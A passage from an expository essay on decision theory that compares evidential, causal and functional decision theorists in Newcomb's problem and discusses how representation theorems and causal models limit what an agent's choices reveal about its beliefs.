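both boxes: 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × p × 1,000,000 + s = 5,000 + 500,000p + s

and these are equal when s is 490,000, whatever p is.

Finally, the agent might follow FDT. It has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor runs a model of its decision function, and the model is right 99 per cent of the time. It has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor instead uses a method that doesn't depend on the function, such as testing for a gene. With such a method, the contents of the box would be the same even if the function's output were different. The sums are the same as for the CDT agent, so this agent also switches at $490,000.

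Each agent's switching point is $1,000,000 multiplied by the difference between two probabilities: that the box is full supposing the agent takes one box, and that it is full supposing the agent takes both. This difference is 0.49 for all three agents. We can infer this difference from the agents' choices, but not whether an agent supposes its acts evidentially, causally or logically. Replacing the million with another sum wouldn't help, because all three switching points would change in the same proportion.

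If we only want to predict what the agent will do with other amounts of money, we can use any of the three descriptions. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, distinguish a model's predictions from its "story", the informal interpretation of the mathematics. They think a plausible story gives us more reason to trust the model's predictions in new cases. Our three stories would lead to different predictions if we convinced the agent that someone had sealed the opaque box a week earlier. The CDT agent would then take both boxes even for a small s, while the other two would still switch at $490,000.

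### How little a finite set of choices rules out

We could also check whether the agent's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, but Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) report in *Constructive Decision Theory* that the existence of an expected utility representation has "little empirical content" in a finite problem. They rely on a result of the economist Konrad Grabiszewski. Savage's theorem starts with a set of states, but we can't observe which states an agent has in mind. So Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, asks what happens if we can choose the states after seeing the preferences.

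Grabiszewski proves that, under certain conditions, we can always find states and probabilities that make an agent an expected utility maximiser, without changing the outcomes or the agent's ranking of the acts. He assumes that there are finitely many acts and outcomes, and that the ranking is complete and transitive. He also assumes that each outcome has an act that is certain to yield it, and that we know which outcomes the agent thinks each act could lead to. Finally, he requires an act with better and worse possible outcomes to rank strictly between the best of them and the worst.

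To prove this, we assign every act a number that fits the ranking, and set the utility of each outcome to the number of the act that is certain to yield it. The number for an uncertain act lies strictly between the utilities of its best and worst outcomes, so we can choose positive probabilities for its outcomes that make its expected utility equal to that number. We then define each state as a list of what every act would yield, and its probability as the product of the probabilities of the outcomes on the list.

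We can apply this to an agent who takes one box in the original version of Newcomb's problem. We might say that taking one box would yield the million with probability 0.99, and that taking both would yield $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. This gives four states:

| One box would yield | Both boxes would yield | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.0099 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.9801 |
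| $0 | $1,001,000 | 0.0001 |
| $0 | $1,000 | 0.0099 |

Savage's formula now gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. But in the second state, the opaque box would be full if the agent took only that box, and empty if it took both. This represents the agent as almost certain that its choice determines what is in the box, even though it may be an EDT agent who does not believe this. With other probabilities, the formula would fit an agent who takes both boxes. Blume and colleagues conclude that expected utility theory gets its testable content from what the states and outcomes mean.

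The one condition that Grabiszewski adds does exclude some agents. In his example, Ann must choose between a holiday in Georgia, which she knows would be good, and one in Hawaii, which might be good or bad. She chooses Hawaii because she has never been there and likes finding out about places. If the only outcomes are a good holiday and a bad one, no probabilities can make Hawaii better than Georgia.

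But the condition allows the preferences that Ellsberg described. In Grabiszewski's version, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is green or blue. People prefer to bet on red over green, but on "green or blue" over "red or blue". Grabiszewski adds a fourth state in which the two preferred bets win and the other two lose. No draw could produce this state, but someone who misunderstood the experiment might give it a small probability. Suppose that probability is 0.01 and each colour has probability 0.33. Then the bet on red wins with probability 0.34 and the bet on green with 0.33, while "green or blue" wins with 0.67 and "red or blue" with 0.66. Any positive probability for the fourth state would produce the same preferences.

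This doesn't make Savage's axioms empty, because his agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, and Grabiszewski's agent ranks only a few. We could offer further bets to find out whether the agent gives the strange state any probability. Grabiszewski accepts this, and says that an experiment can refute expected utility theory only if it is part of a larger one that rules out all such extra states. But we can't offer every bet we might want. *A Note on States and Acts* points out that if each state specifies what every act would yield, some of the functions that Savage's agent has to rank will contradict the states. It discusses three ways of dealing with these functions, and finds that each limits what we can learn about beliefs from choices.

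Whether an agent satisfies the axioms can also depend on how we describe the outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) considers agents who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Their preferences can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if we describe each outcome only by what actually happened, but can satisfy them if we also include what would have happened.

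### Observing a variable and setting it

We need a different kind of preference to find out what an agent believes about causes. In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) describes an analyst, Alex, who bets on Mr Kane's earnings. Alex may bet differently after observing that Kane earned a degree than after forcing him to get one.

Suppose Alex thinks that half of all people have high ability, and that 80 per cent of them get a degree, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Among people with degrees, 90 per cent of those with high ability and 50 per cent of the others go on to earn a lot. If Alex observes that Kane has a degree, the probability that he has high ability is 0.8. If Alex forces him to get one, it stays at 0.5. The probability that Kane will earn a lot is therefore

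after observing the degree: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82
after forcing the degree: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

In the first case, but not in the second, Alex should pay 75 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if Kane earns a lot.

In Schenone's theory, the agent ranks pairs of a policy and a bet. A policy sets some variables to particular values, and the bet pays according to the variables that the policy leaves alone. In the agent's view, one variable directly causes another if setting the first affects which bets on the second the agent prefers, even when the policy also sets all the other variables. If ability affected earnings only through education, for example, ability would make no difference to earnings once the policy had set education.

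Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility given any policy, gives every state a positive probability, and values money in the same way whatever the policy. He also assumes that the variables include every common cause that might matter, if necessary by adding one for unknown factors. His three main axioms are then:

- No variable causes itself, directly or through other variables.
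- The causes of a variable give information about it that the agent can't get from its other causes.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the agent knows the causes of both.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when a single diagram can represent its beliefs under every policy. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and no other such diagram represents the same beliefs. A fourth axiom requires the agent's beliefs about a variable to be the same whether it observed the values of all the variable's causes or set them. The agent's beliefs given a policy then equal Pearl's probabilities of the form P(o | do(a)), and we can calculate them from its ordinary beliefs, as we did with Kane's earnings.

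Schenone offers his axioms as standards for an analyst's statistical model and doesn't claim that people satisfy them. Like Savage's, his theorem assumes that money is worth the same to the agent in every state. The axioms apply only to comparisons between bets that come with the same policy. They don't constrain which policy the agent should choose, so a causal theorist and an evidential theorist who agree about what causes what can both satisfy them.

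We also have to be careful about what counts as setting a variable. Alex learns nothing about Kane's ability by forcing him to get a degree. But if you decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem, you learn something about yourself, and you should bet heavily that the box is full, whichever theory you follow. Someone who treated your decision as a policy might mistakenly conclude that you think it affects what is in the box. To find out what you think your act would cause, we would have to make you take one box in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen.

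### Ranking interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont use an agent's ranking of interventions instead of bets. Some of these interventions are conditional, such as "if the interest rate is 5 per cent, borrow $1,000,000". Their central idea is to find out what the agent thinks an intervention would lead to by adding a second intervention. Suppose the room is cold, and the agent is indifferent between "set the thermostat to 20 degrees" and "set the thermostat to 20 degrees and make the room 20 degrees". The agent presumably thinks that setting the thermostat would be enough to warm the room to 20 degrees.

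Their theorem has five axioms:

- **Cancellation.** Suppose two equally long lists of actions contain the same interventions, the same number of times, in every possible situation. If each action in the first list except the last is at least as good as its partner in the second list, then the last action in the second list must be at least as good as the last in the first.
- **Model uniqueness.** The agent may be uncertain about external factors, but not about how variables affect one another.
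- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, each of the other variables has some value.
- **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** Causal influence never runs in a circle.

These axioms are necessary and sufficient for the earlier representation, which consists of a causal model, probabilities and utilities. The ranking determines the causal model if and only if it also satisfies a stronger version of definiteness, which requires the method of adding a second intervention to single out exactly one value for each variable. This fails if the agent doesn't care how warm the room is. It is then indifferent to adding either "make the room 20 degrees" or "make the room 10 degrees", so we can't tell whether it thinks the thermostat works.

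Only the causal model is unique. Utility can depend on the external factors, so we can still change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate, as we did for the woman who needed a taxi in the rain.

The cancellation axiom is stronger than it looks when applied to an agent's own choices. An EDT agent might prefer taking both boxes given that the opaque box is full, and also given that it is empty, but prefer taking one when it doesn't know which. Cancellation forbids this, for the same reason that the argument from dominance does. The theorem applies to this agent's choices only if the agent treats them as interventions, which the evidential theorist refuses to do. The agent could still satisfy the axioms if we asked it only about interventions by somebody else.

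Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, make this assumption explicitly. Their version of Savage's theorem is for agents who don't know the true causal model, and it treats the actions an agent chooses as interventions from the start. The result shows how a causal decision maker should deal with uncertainty about causes, but it can't give an evidential theorist a reason to adopt causal decision theory.

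### From causal beliefs to choices

Suppose we have recovered an agent's causal model of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's character affects both its choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. With suitable probabilities, this model implies that the box is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent takes one box. It also implies that making the agent take one box wouldn't change the probability that the box is full. An EDT agent decides using the first fact, and a CDT agent decides using the second. Both can accept the whole model, so knowing that an agent has it doesn't tell us which fact the agent uses, or which it ought to use.

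Recent work on causal models leaves this gap open. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent who copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly. The proof is a good reason to expect capable agents to have causal beliefs, but an EDT agent needs such beliefs too, for example to work out how likely an outcome is given an act in a situation it has never faced.

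*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines EDT and CDT using the same kind of causal model and proposes a third rule, personal decision theory, which tells agents to choose the option that, by their own estimate, would give them the most utility. To argue for this rule, Sjölander imagines making everyone in a population follow a given theory and measures how well they do. He shows that his rule is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. His argument therefore needs a standard of performance as well as a causal model, and we have already seen how much a verdict can depend on the standard.

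### Doing, learning and being made to do

We can often tell a CDT agent from an EDT agent by asking what it would like to do and, if it had already chosen but forgotten its choice, what it would like to learn it had done. An EDT agent would give the same answer to both questions, but a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem may take both boxes and still hope to learn that it took only one.

A third question is what the agent would like a machine to make it do, if a coin toss that nobody could predict settles how the machine moves its hand. We can put all three questions to the agents from the first example, after filling in some details. The EDT agent is sure that there is no hidden device. The CDT agent thinks that, if there is no device, the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. The FDT agent thinks that testing for the gene is also 99 per cent accurate. Each agent switches from one box to both at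 these amounts:

| Agent | What it does | What it hopes to learn | What it wants the machine to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $490,000 | $490,000 | $0 |
| CDT | $490,000 | $980,000 | $490,000 |
| FDT | $490,000 | $980,000 | $0 |

The CDT and FDT agents both think that their choice matches the contents of the box 99 per cent of the time. Whatever explains the match, learning that they took one box is better news than learning that they took both, as long as s is below (0.99 − 0.01) × 1,000,000 = 980,000. The CDT agent's device would still react if the machine moved the agent's hand, so the agent's third answer is the same as its first. The other two agents don't think the machine could affect what is in the box, so they want the machine to take both boxes however little the transparent one contains.

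These answers distinguish the three agents, but only because we stipulated what they believe. Another CDT agent might suspect that a device scans its brain while it decides and ignores what its hand does. It would give the same answers to all three questions as the FDT agent. To tell those two apart, we could again convince them that someone sealed the box a week ago, since only the CDT agent would then take both boxes for any s. But we would have to know that both agents believed us and that neither thought its choice could affect the past.

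FDT also uses a belief that we can't measure with bets. Suppose we offer the agent a bet on what is in the box, and the bet counts only if the agent's decision function outputs "take both boxes". If the function outputs "take one box", we have to call the bet off, and no possible events would have let us settle it. We could instead offer bets about an agent with a different function, but as we saw with the twins, FDT can give different advice under that supposition.
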